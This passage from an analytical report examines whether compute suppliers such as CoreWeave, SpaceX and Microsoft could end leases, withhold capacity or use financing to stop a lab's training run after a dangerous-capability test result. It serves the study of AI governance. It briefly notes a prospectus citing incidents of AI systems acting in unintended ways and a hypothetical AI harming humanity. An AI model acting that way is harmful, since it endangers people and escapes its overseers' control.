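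CoreWeave's terms vary a good deal among its customers. CoreWeave (2026) reports that it changed an agreement with an investor, MagAI Ventures, in February 2025 to give both sides some rights to terminate for convenience, meaning without a breach. CoreWeave held a $230 million deposit from MagAI for future computing services, and the change required it to treat that deposit as a loan in its accounts. A provider that relies on long-term commitments therefore has a financial reason to avoid contracts that either side can easily leave.

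The redactions leave some doubt about what the parties agreed. CoreWeave is allowed to redact only information that it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. A right to shut down OpenAI over safety would presumably interest investors a great deal, so the redacted text is unlikely to contain one. This is only an inference, however, and CoreWeave evidently considered even the liability caps immaterial, since it redacted them.

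Meta and OpenAI are also unusual customers. They are among the world's largest buyers of computing, with the lawyers and the orders to negotiate favorable terms, and CoreWeave was a young company that needed their business. A hyperscaler with many thousands of customers may concede less, and a small lab probably signs something close to the public terms. The lab in the test case, at $438 million a year, would fall somewhere between the two. Its contract might allow termination for an AUP violation, as Meta's does, or rule it out, as OpenAI's does, and the founder had good reason to ask for the second.

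## The SpaceX–Anthropic lease and termination on notice

CoreWeave can end its contract with OpenAI only after a serious breach or an insolvency. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, rents chips to Anthropic on looser terms. After an initial fixed period, either side can end the lease on 90 days' notice without giving a reason. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, because it has absorbed xAI, the AI lab Musk founded, which makes the Grok models. Musk has claimed publicly that SpaceX may take the machines back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity.

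### How the terms changed

In May 2026, Anthropic did not have enough compute for its customers. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. xAI had built it to train Grok but had since moved its training to the newer Colossus 2.

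Three months earlier, Musk had called Anthropic "evil" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). He now wrote on X that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff and was impressed. In a second post, he reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity" (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Willison presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm.

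Two weeks later, SpaceX published the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all, but that either party could leave on 90 days' notice. On 28 May, Musk described the same deal on X as a 180-day lease. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the machines back if compute became scarce, but would give Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp".

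SpaceX then added to its prospectus an initial three-month period during which neither side could give notice. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* points out that this period plus the 90 days' notice makes a minimum of about six months, which fits Musk's figure.

Anthropic's prospectus for its own listing, filed in October, described much larger agreements, which the two companies had amended since May. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the two companies' filings in the newsletter article *Anthropic and SpaceX* and found that the monthly fee had grown about 2.5-fold and that the first date for giving notice had moved from August to the following January. Anthropic may spend up to $120.5 billion, but that maximum assumes neither company terminates early.

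SpaceX signed a similar agreement with Google on 5 June for about 110,000 GPUs. Google could terminate it or take fewer chips if SpaceX missed its 30 September delivery deadline by more than a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

| Agreement | Monthly fee at full delivery | End of term | Earliest notice by either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on the June terms | $1.25 billion | May 2029 | About August 2026 |
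| Anthropic, on the October terms | About $3.1 billion | During 2029 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for another |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | January 2027 |

### Whether the contract mentions harm to humanity

SpaceX has not published its agreements with Anthropic. The day after Musk's posts about the 180-day lease, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them. A company that goes public has to file any contract its business substantially depends on. SpaceX replied that its business did not depend on these agreements. It said that it could easily rent the machines to someone else or use them for its own models, and that either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", according to Cape Fear Advisors, which quotes the letter.

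SpaceX and Anthropic mention the 90 days' notice but no safety condition in the passages of their prospectuses that describe how the agreements can end. The 6 May announcement did not mention one either, and Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract contained one. The evidence for the "harm humanity" clause is therefore Musk's statement.

Musk may have been describing SpaceX's right to terminate on notice. SpaceX can use that right for any reason, including harm to humanity by Anthropic's AI, so his post could be accurate even if the contract has no clause about such harm. A separate clause would add to SpaceX's rights only if it let SpaceX act during the first fixed period or in less than 90 days.

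Even then, it might not cover the test case, because Musk wrote about an AI that "engages in actions", and the founder's model has so far only shown a dangerous capability in the lab's own tests.

### Why notice makes a safety clause almost unnecessary

A supplier that relies on a safety clause has to show that the clause applies. It would have to argue about what "harm" means, perhaps wait out a cure period, and risk paying damages if a judge disagreed. A supplier that ends the contract on notice avoids all this. US courts generally enforce an express right to end a contract without cause and do not examine the motive, although competition law can limit the right.

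The supplier's limited knowledge also matters less if it can terminate on notice. It needs no evidence to give notice, so it could act on a suspicion, including a false one. If it terminated for a breach instead, it would eventually have to produce evidence, which could expose a staff member who had told it about the test results.

A supplier that ends a lease on notice gives up the remaining rent. Suppose the founder's supplier could end the contract on 90 days' notice and gave notice on day 45. The lab would pay rent until day 135, and the supplier would give up $1.15 billion in rent for the remaining 960 days. If it found a new customer at the same price, it would lose nothing. If the new customer paid $2.00 per GPU-hour instead of $2.50, the supplier would lose about $230 million. Under Meta's contract with CoreWeave, by contrast, a customer whose breach ended the contract would have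 to make up that difference.

SpaceX seems to offer these terms routinely. In its report for the third quarter of 2026, it said its cloud contracts typically last three years and let either party leave on 90 days' notice. Most large contracts are stricter. Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft mostly cannot be cancelled unless one side commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). A supplier that has borrowed against its customers' promises to pay, as CoreWeave has, could hardly let them leave so easily.

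### Ninety days' notice against a 90-day run

In the test case, notice on day 45 would end the service on day 135, which is 45 days after the run finishes. Even if the supplier gave notice on the first day of the run, the service would end only once the model was complete. A founder who started training on the first day of a lease with a three-month initial fixed period, like the one in Anthropic's June terms, would finish before the supplier could give notice.

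Shorter notice, such as the 30 days in Google Cloud's public terms, would be more effective at stopping a run. Longer runs are also more vulnerable to termination. If a supplier gave 90 days' notice halfway through a nine-month run, the lab would lose the machines with about 45 days of training left. But it would have had three months to copy its checkpoints and look for another cluster, so the delay might be only a few days.

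Notice could still put pressure on the founder. After the run he would need machines to test the model, serve customers and train the next one, and he would know when he was going to lose them. The supplier could offer to withdraw the notice if he paused the run. He might accept if 20,000 GPUs were hard to find elsewhere. But he could also finish the model first and negotiate afterwards, when it would be too late for the supplier to ask for a pause.

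SpaceX probably could not stop a training run at Anthropic even if it could end the lease immediately. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Tom Brown, who runs compute at Anthropic, said in May that the machines would go mainly to inference, or running finished models for users. If SpaceX took them back, Claude's users would notice first. Anthropic might then move chips from training to inference, which would slow its training. But that would be Anthropic's choice, and it might accept slower service instead.

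### SpaceX's other reasons for taking the machines back

SpaceX doesn't have to give a reason for ending the lease, so it could hide its motive. It told the regulator that it had negotiated the right to exit partly for flexibility, and Musk has said publicly that SpaceX might need the compute itself. If SpaceX gave notice the week after Claude caused serious harm, outsiders could not tell whether it was responding to the harm or wanted more chips for Grok.

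Price could also give SpaceX a motive to end Anthropic's lease. On the June terms, Anthropic paid about $3,850 a month for each GPU, while Google agreed to pay about $8,360. The figures are not strictly comparable because Google may be getting newer chips, but the gap is large enough to make ending the cheaper lease tempting.

SpaceX's safety and competitive motives for cutting off Anthropic also tend to grow together, because a more capable Claude is easier to believe dangerous and gives SpaceX more to gain from slowing Anthropic down. Anthropic could therefore dismiss a sincere warning as rivalry, and other suppliers would learn little from it. SpaceX could make its concern more credible by naming the danger, offering to restore the service once Anthropic had dealt with it, and not using the machines for Grok in the meantime. These steps would be expensive, and the contract apparently requires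 none of them.

For now, SpaceX has a stronger reason to keep its tenant. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, drawing on a New York Times report, puts all such leases together at more than half of revenue.

That may be slightly too high for the third quarter. SpaceX's whole AI segment brought in $7.56 billion that quarter, or 52 per cent of the company's revenue, according to the German stock-market report *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*. The segment had brought in $818 million in the first quarter, before the leases began. If its other business stayed at that level, the leases made up about 46 per cent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. Google's full fee started in October, so the leases' share may well have passed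 half by November.

SpaceX also has less use for the machines than Musk's remarks in May suggested. xAI had used less than half of Colossus's capacity the year before, according to internal documents cited by the New York Times. In August, Musk renamed an engineering team's group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". SpaceX could need the chips again if Grok improved.

SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily find other customers, in which case ending the lease would cost it little. This was more plausible when the rent was $1.25 billion a month than it is at $3.1 billion, because few companies can rent that much capacity at once. Even a one-month gap between tenants would cost SpaceX $3.1 billion in rent.

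In July, when an X user suggested that Musk could "kill" Anthropic, he replied that he "would never cut them off" (Washington Examiner, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*, 2026). That promise does not remove the contractual right to terminate the lease on notice. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed in May, put the odds that the deal would last two years at 80 per cent. He was less concerned about the wording of the clause than about Musk, who "can change his mind".

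### No notice so far

Nobody had reported a termination notice from either side by 17 November 2026, according to Infobae. Under the June terms, SpaceX could have given notice from about August, but it instead agreed to rent out more machines and to wait longer before it could take them back. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus cites cybersecurity incidents from that year as an example of AI systems acting in unintended ways. SpaceX evidently did not consider them a strong enough reason to end the lease and lose the rent.

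If either side gave notice as soon as the October terms allow, the first agreement would end in about April 2027 and the second in about June. According to an unconfirmed account of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts that circulated on X in November, Anthropic planned to leave by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be happy to take the compute back but that he expected the opposite, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pourrait abandonner rapidement son partenariat avec SpaceX*. Later that month, he said that Google wanted more compute as well (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

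SpaceX might not publicly disclose a termination notice. Cape Fear Advisors argued in July that the company would have to do so promptly, as US-listed companies must when a material contract ends. But SpaceX treats these agreements as ordinary business. None of its filings between its June prospectus and the end of October named Anthropic, even though the rent had more than doubled. Investors learned the new terms from Anthropic and might have to learn of a termination notice the same way.

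## Reserved capacity and dependence on a few customers at GPU clouds

SpaceX can afford to let its customers leave on 90 days' notice, but a GPU cloud such as CoreWeave has usually borrowed against its customers' contracts. If it refuses to serve a customer, it loses that customer's payments and may have to repay the loan early. How much this would hurt depends mostly on how soon it could rent the capacity to someone else, and at what price.

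### How a reservation works

CoreWeave usually signs a large reservation before it owns the machines. CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026) quotes CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator: "Customer contracts come first, and investment follows." The lab signs an order form that sets a price and a delivery date, and CoreWeave then buys the equipment. According to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, CoreWeave generally orders only what it needs for its customers, whose contracts specify Nvidia's GPUs.

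The lab often pays part of the price in advance. In November, CoreWeave (2026) expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the next three months, compared with capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion for the whole year.

OpenAI seems to have negotiated to pay late instead of in advance. The terms of one CoreWeave loan, which depends on an OpenAI contract, compare each three months of bills with the cash projected for a year later, "on a net 360 basis". This suggests that OpenAI has about 360 days to pay. In a dispute, a lab that pays a year late can withhold the money rather than having to ask for it back. For the founder's lab, that would be a year's rent, or $438 million.

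Lenders provide much of the rest of the money. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary, which takes over the customer's order and borrows in stages as it buys the machines. Once the machines are ready, the customer starts paying its take-or-pay fees, which the lenders rely on for repayment. Committed contracts accounted for 98 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

A reservation also binds the provider. Because the provider has set machines aside for one lab, it can't claim to have run out of capacity, as it could with a customer who rents by the hour.

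### What the lenders could do if a contract ended

The loan that depends on the OpenAI contract lets CoreWeave borrow up to $2.6 billion. CoreWeave finalized it in the third quarter of 2025 (CoreWeave, 2025) and owed $1.7 billion on it by the end of March 2026.

If the contract ended for good, income would soon fall below the loan's 85 per cent minimum. CoreWeave could cover the shortfall with its own money for three months, but it would fail the loan's income test in the fourth.

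Finding another tenant might not help CoreWeave, because the test counts only money from the OpenAI contract and money that CoreWeave puts in itself. On that wording, CoreWeave would need the lenders' consent to count a new customer's rent. From October 2027, the lenders will also require income of at least 1.4 times the interest and repayments due.

When a borrower fails such a test, lenders can usually stop lending more, demand the whole loan back at once and take the collateral, which is typically the machines and the right to the rent. They might prefer to negotiate, because a seized GPU earns nothing until someone rents it. Negotiating would still give them a say in what CoreWeave did next, and they might press it to take the old customer back.

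CoreWeave guarantees this loan, so the lenders may also have a claim on the parent company. A newer March 2026 loan of up to $8.5 billion is safer for the parent. According to CoreWeave, the lenders could take the subsidiary and its assets after a default but, with limited exceptions, could not pursue the rest of the group. The subsidiary must hold enough cash to cover about three months of interest, repayments and operating costs. That would probably be enough for a 60-day gap between tenants, but not a six-month one.

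The provider would also still owe rent. CoreWeave's data-centre and office leases have an average of 11 years left, more than twice the length of its typical customer contract. It has signed further leases worth $40.7 billion that have not yet begun.

### How much CoreWeave depends on its largest customers

CoreWeave depends less on any one customer than it did in 2025, but it owes far more money.

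| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest customer's share of revenue | 72% (first quarter) | 45% (first quarter) |
| Second-largest customer's share | Under 10% (first quarter) | 20% (first quarter) |
| Revenue under contract but not yet earned | $55.6 billion (September) | $132.5 billion (September) |
| Total debt | $21.6 billion (December) | $46.9 billion (September) |
| Net interest expense | $310 million (third quarter) | $846 million (third quarter) |

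CoreWeave does not name the customers behind these shares. Its contracted future revenue is less concentrated than its current revenue. In November 2025, no customer accounted for more than 35 per cent of it, down from 85 per cent at the start of that year, according to Alpha Spread's summary of CoreWeave's earnings call.

As of September 2025, OpenAI had committed to pay CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion, which would be at most 17 per cent of CoreWeave's latest contracted total. OpenAI has since expanded its business with CoreWeave, but CoreWeave gave no new figure for OpenAI's commitments in its results for the third quarter of 2026. Meta agreed in 2025 to pay CoreWeave up to $14.2 billion, and in March 2026 it agreed to pay up to another $21 billion.

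Other suppliers have tied themselves to a few large customers. In September 2025, Nebius announced a $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft, and the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. That averages about $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue in its 2025 financial year.

The founder's lab would be a minor customer by comparison, with rent of about $110 million a quarter, or 3 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But CoreWeave's operating income that quarter was $207 million, and most of a provider's costs, such as buildings and depreciation, continue when a customer leaves. Losing this lab without a replacement could therefore cut operating income by about half. CoreWeave was already paying four times its operating income in interest.

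### What it would cost to refuse the founder

Suppose the provider ends the founder's lease with two years left, and the machines stand idle for 60 days. The provider loses $1.2 million in rent a day, or $72 million. A new tenant then rents the machines for the remaining 670 days at $2.00 per GPU-hour instead of $2.50, which costs the provider another $161 million. The total loss is about $233 million, or 27 per cent of the $876 million that the founder's lab still had to pay.

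If the new tenant pays $3.00, the higher rent brings in an extra $161 million. Subtracting the rent lost during the 60 idle days leaves the provider about $89 million better off for refusing. It would break even at a new price of about $2.72.

These sums assume that the provider had a right to end the lease and that the lab owes it nothing afterwards. If the provider breached the contract, the lab would pay an extra $175 million over two years to rent elsewhere at $3.00. If the provider had to pay that as damages, its $89 million gain would become an $86 million loss.

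| Market | Idle time and new price | Result if the provider may end the lease | Result if it breaches and pays the lab's extra rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glut | 180 days, then $1.50 | Loss of $480 million | Loss of $480 million |
| Weak demand | 60 days, then $2.00 | Loss of $233 million | Loss of $233 million |
| Shortage | 60 days, then $3.00 | Gain of $89 million | Loss of $86 million |
| Severe shortage | 7 days, then $3.50 | Gain of $339 million | Loss of $12 million |

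In a glut, the lab could rent more cheaply elsewhere and would have no extra rent to claim, but the provider would still lose more than half of the remaining income. In a shortage, the damages would cancel the provider's gain from the higher price, and it would lose only the rent for the idle days. A contractual right to refuse is therefore worth most when GPUs are scarce.

The loan would make these differences larger. Suppose the provider borrowed $600 million when the lease began, to be repaid evenly over three years. With two years left, it would still owe $400 million. In a shortage, it could probably refinance that debt against the new tenant's contract. In a glut, the lenders might demand repayment while the machines were earning nothing, and a provider without other income could go bankrupt.

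A shortage also makes a refusal more effective. If every large cluster is taken, the founder may need months to find another 20,000 GPUs. In a glut, he could copy his checkpoints to a competitor's cluster and resume within a week or so, and the provider would have lost $480 million.

### The shortage of late 2026

In November 2026, a provider in CoreWeave's position could refuse a customer of this size fairly cheaply. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026) had already reported a shortage in August. CoreWeave raised prices across its products by 25 per cent in July and by another 10 per cent later in the quarter, according to *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (International Business Times, 2026). Together, the increases would raise a $2.50 price to about $3.44, although a multi-year lease might not follow the list price.

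Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that rents rose by 30 to 50 per cent in one quarter even for Nvidia's older Ampere and Hopper chips. This matters to a provider deciding whether to cut off a lab partway through a lease, because it would then have used machines to rent out. Nvidia has also promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity, which should shorten any gap between customers.

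High prices also give the provider a commercial motive for ending the lease, as in SpaceX's case, and the founder would point to that motive in court and in public.

Investors are less sure that the shortage will last. CoreWeave's shares fell by more than 40 per cent in the month before its November results, which CNA attributes to worries about its heavy borrowing and rising interest rates. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, put CoreWeave's pre-tax return on invested capital at 2 to 3 per cent, according to International Business Times. CoreWeave pays 7 to 15 per cent a year on the loans that finance its machines. If Chanos is right, it could not afford to have many clusters without customers.

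A provider that expects prices to fall has reason to keep its existing customers, because a lease signed at today's price would soon bring in more than the market rate. The cost of refusing service therefore depends on expected prices over the next two years as well as on how many buyers are waiting today.

### Liability and reputation

A refusal could also save the provider money. If the founder's model later harmed people, the victims might sue the provider, particularly if the lab could not pay. CoreWeave warns investors that its customers' controversial uses of AI could cause it "brand or reputational harm, competitive harm, or legal liability".

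US courts rarely hold a company responsible for what a customer does with an ordinary service. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by letting Islamic State use their platforms. The companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else, and nothing connected them closely to the attack. A cloud provider could make a similar defense and add that the harm resulted from the lab's later decisions, perhaps involving a copy of the model on someone else's computers.

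This defence would be weaker if the provider had known about the test result. A provider that learns of a dangerous capability and keeps the machines running looks more like someone who lends a car to a driver they know is drunk, which courts call negligent entrustment. A victim could ask a court to apply the idea to rented computers, though it is far from clear that the court would agree. The risk of liability gives an informed provider a reason to act, but it also discourages other providers from asking what their customers are training.

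Suppose the provider thinks it might have to pay $10 billion because of the founder's model. A refusal that costs $233 million would be worth the money if it lowered the probability of that payment by about 2.3 percentage points. The refusal might do little to prevent the harm, since the founder could still finish the model elsewhere. It might do more to protect the provider in court, because the provider could show that it had stopped as soon as it knew.

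The largest dangers add little to this incentive because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. CoreWeave's shares were worth about $31.6 billion after its November results. A catastrophe that cost the world $1 trillion would cost its shareholders no more than a lawsuit just large enough to bankrupt the company. An indemnity from the lab would weaken the incentive further for claims the lab could afford to pay.

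The provider's reputation could suffer whether or not it stopped the run. The public and its own staff might blame it for ignoring a warning. But if it acted, other labs would wonder whether it might switch them off over a disputed test. A lab about to sign a five-year lease could choose a competitor or demand terms like OpenAI's. The provider can worry less about this while demand exceeds its capacity, as it does now at CoreWeave.

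### Delays, renewals and the next order

A provider can also put pressure on a lab without ending its lease, for example by delivering the lab's next cluster late. Outsiders might not notice, because data centres often fall behind schedule for ordinary reasons. In November 2025, CoreWeave announced that a developer was late with some of its buildings. The customer accepted new delivery dates and the contract kept its full value, according to Fortune (2025).

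A deliberate delay would be riskier, because the provider would probably breach the contract and would have to lie about the cause. The provider would also earn no rent from the unfinished cluster. Under its $8.5 billion loan, CoreWeave may have to start repaying earlier if a site misses its delivery date. Lenders also watch for delays. Until May 2026, the borrower on the OpenAI-backed loan had to send its lenders monthly updates and try to have an on-site construction consultant confirm them.

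Refusing the next order is simpler and safer. A master services agreement doesn't normally oblige the provider to accept later orders, so the provider can decline one without giving a reason. The founder's current run would continue, but if he planned to train a larger model next, he would need more machines and might agree to a pause now to get them.

A lab can protect itself against such a refusal by negotiating an option on extra capacity, because the provider then can't refuse the extra machines without breaking its contract. Meta had such an option with CoreWeave and used it in March 2026 as part of its $21 billion order.

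Declining to renew a lease is usually too slow a way to stop a training run. OpenAI's order from September 2025 runs until May 2031. At the end of March, CoreWeave expected to earn a quarter of its contracted revenue more than four years later. By the time such a lease expired, the lab could have trained several generations of models. Shorter leases would let a provider decide more often whether to renew, and lenders have begun to accept them. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan, its first for shorter customer contracts.

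When capacity is short, a provider has to choose among its customers anyway. Intrator told analysts in November that CoreWeave could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was holding some back, Gulf News reports. CoreWeave could offer that capacity first to labs that share their safety tests or give it the right to suspend dangerous runs. This would cost CoreWeave almost nothing if those labs paid the same price as other buyers.

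A good time to negotiate a clause letting the provider suspend the lease for safety reasons would be when the lab orders the machines, because the lab needs them and the provider has not yet borrowed against the order. Lenders might offer less money against a lease that the provider could interrupt. They would have less reason to object if the lab had to keep paying during a safety suspension, as it already does when it leaves its machines idle.

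## Compute paid for with equity

A cloud provider can most easily ask for safety terms when a lab orders computing, and it has more bargaining power if it also finances the order. In a credit-for-equity deal, the provider gives the lab cash, or credits that can be spent only on the provider's cloud, in exchange for shares or notes that convert into shares. The lab also promises to rent a minimum amount of computing from the provider, so much of the money comes back as revenue.

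A deal to provide compute in exchange for equity could help a provider slow a training run if the provider controls when the lab gets its credits or whether the lab may rent from anyone else. But the deal also makes the provider a part-owner, so it loses money when the lab does.

### How the money comes back

Suppose a provider buys 10 per cent of the founder's lab for $600 million, and the lab signs the same three-year lease as before, for $1.314 billion. At $1.2 million a day, the provider gets its investment back as rent in 500 days. If the machines cost it $900 million to buy and run over the three years, it spends $1.5 billion in total and receives $1.314 billion. It has acquired a stake worth $600 million on paper for about $186 million.

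Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, call this "circular spending". The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the cloud companies expected to recover the cost of its equipment even if its lab ran out of money, by renting the equipment to others or using it itself. A provider in that position could also recover its equipment costs if it lost the lab over a safety dispute, but it would still risk a loss on its shares in the lab.

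### Microsoft's shrinking rights over OpenAI's compute

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its "exclusive cloud provider", an arrangement the companies reaffirmed in 2023. Exclusivity gave Microsoft more power over a lab's training than any other right in these deals. If Microsoft had declined to build OpenAI's next cluster, OpenAI would have needed its consent to rent one elsewhere. OpenAI could have argued that Microsoft couldn't insist on exclusivity while refusing to supply the cluster, but its competitors would have kept training during the dispute.

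In January 2025, Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity with OpenAI for a right of first refusal on new capacity, and approved OpenAI's plans to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. Under a right of first refusal, the lab has to offer each new order to the provider first. The provider could delay its answer, or accept the order and deliver late. But if it declines, the lab can buy from a competitor, so the right is of little use to a provider that wants the lab to have no cluster at all.

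Microsoft also gave up this right in OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025, as Microsoft (2025) and OpenAI announced. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) argues that this suited both companies. OpenAI had already committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, far more than Microsoft would want to finance. To keep other suppliers out, Microsoft would have had to build everything OpenAI asked for.

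Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April 2026. According to Index.vn, OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot or does not want to support them, but OpenAI may also offer them on other clouds. These terms cover the sale of finished models and give Microsoft no say over where OpenAI trains. Two months earlier, Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which made it the second cloud company among OpenAI's investors.

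Microsoft has kept its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. In 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing and data to continue the work itself. A provider with such a licence could stop a lab's training run and then do similar training itself. The lab would have good reason to doubt that the provider's motive was safety, and the dangerous model might still be built.

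### Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic

Amazon and Google put money into Anthropic in stages. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more tied to commercial milestones, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. Google has committed up to $40 billion, also tied to milestones, according to Liyanage (2026), in *Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic’s IPO*.

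Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports a closing price of $97 on the first day. Google bought another $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing, and this purchase counts towards its earlier commitment. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that both sales had closed.

The stakes in the table come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*, and the spending commitments come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The amount Google still has to pay is an estimate from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, which reports that the share purchase could reduce a $20 billion provision for convertible notes by up to $10 billion.

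| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic after the listing | 14.7% | 13.7% |
| Value at $97 a share | About $186 billion | About $172 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $110 billion by April 2036 | $114.5 billion by 2033 |
| Money the investor may still provide | Up to $15 billion | About $10 billion in notes |

Amazon's remaining $15 billion comes in $5 billion instalments, each of which depends on a computing capacity milestone. Reports differ on which company must meet it. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* and NDTV Profit, both summarising Anthropic's prospectus, name Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* interprets Amazon's quarterly report to mean that the credit becomes available when Amazon delivers the computing.

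If Amazon has to meet the milestones by delivering machines, it could slow Anthropic down by delivering late, which would delay both the machines and the loan. If Anthropic has to meet them, perhaps by taking up a certain amount of capacity, a pause in training could cost it the next instalment, giving it a financial reason to continue. The first arrangement seems more natural for a loan that helps a customer pay for machines as they arrive, but the reports do not make clear which one applies.

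Either way, Anthropic no longer urgently needs the money, so withholding $5 billion would hardly interrupt a run. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, points out that the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. The share sales brought in roughly $117 billion more, including proceeds from the extra shares the underwriters bought.

Amazon and Google have little say as shareholders in Anthropic. Their shares carry no votes, and Amazon has no board seat or board observer. Any power to slow Anthropic's training would have to come from the computing contracts.

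Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google the difference if it spends less than it promised, and it cannot easily cancel these contracts. These terms make leaving expensive, but they don't establish when Amazon may suspend the service. Anthropic warns investors that its computing could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" by suppliers, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Companies list such risks whether or not a contract makes them likely, so the warning is weak evidence that suppliers have a right to stop a run.

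Anthropic can also turn to other suppliers. In its May 2026 funding announcement, which its investor GIC republished, Anthropic still called AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner" but also listed new capacity from Google and SpaceX.

### Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines

Younger labs with one dominant founder are closer to the test case. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. In April 2025, Google Cloud announced that it would supply the lab with TPUs, Google's AI chips. Reuters reported the same week that Google's parent company had invested in the lab.

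Thinking Machines, the lab led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, also rents computing power from Google. The investors it announced in July 2025 included the chip makers Nvidia and AMD but not Google. According to press reports, Murati's vote on the board outweighs those of all the other directors combined. Outsiders would therefore struggle to restrain her through the board, which makes a supplier's ability to withhold chips or computing power more important.

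Both labs are private, so they do not have to publish their contracts, as listed companies sometimes must. A young lab probably has to accept stricter terms than Anthropic, which can make its three cloud investors compete with one another. However, a well-known founder can attract several bidders before training anything.

### What the FTC staff found

The FTC's study covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, mostly as they stood in September 2024. FTC staff had access to the contracts but anonymised much of what they published, so readers often cannot tell which company held which right.

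At least one deal let senior executives of the cloud company advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Most of the details are redacted. If starting a large training run counted as an important decision, the provider could object before the lab began, when plans are easiest to change. But the founder in the test case has already continued despite his staff's objections, and he could also ignore objections from a supplier that had only a right to be consulted.

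Information could be more useful to the provider. At least one cloud company received its lab's financial and performance data, and at least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other's teams. The staff found that one company described these employees as its main channel for passing on technical knowledge. An engineer working inside the lab might hear about a dangerous test result that the provider could not learn about from its own machines. Confidentiality terms would probably limit what the engineer could pass on, and the provider would still need a right to act on it.

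Several deals restricted the labs' business with other cloud companies. In at least one, the lab could not release a new model through its own service until the model was available on the partner's cloud. A provider with such a term could delay a release by being slow to put the model on its platform, but the lab could keep training in the meantime.

The staff also examined what makes it hard for a lab to change providers. A lab that leaves early may still have to pay the minimum it agreed to spend, on top of what it pays the new provider. It may also lose discounts, some of which were much larger than those the cloud companies advertised. If a supplier stops a run partway through, though, the chips are probably the biggest obstacle to switching. Amazon's Trainium chips need different software from Nvidia's, so a lab that has trained on one has to rewrite part of its code before it can use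 the other.

This could make a stop last much longer than the earlier examples suggest. The founder's checkpoint would survive, but he could not simply load it on a cluster of Nvidia GPUs if his lab had built its training software around Trainium. Adapting the software might take weeks or months. Moving an entire lab can take even longer. The FTC staff found signs that OpenAI was still moving to Azure 17 months after it agreed to move.

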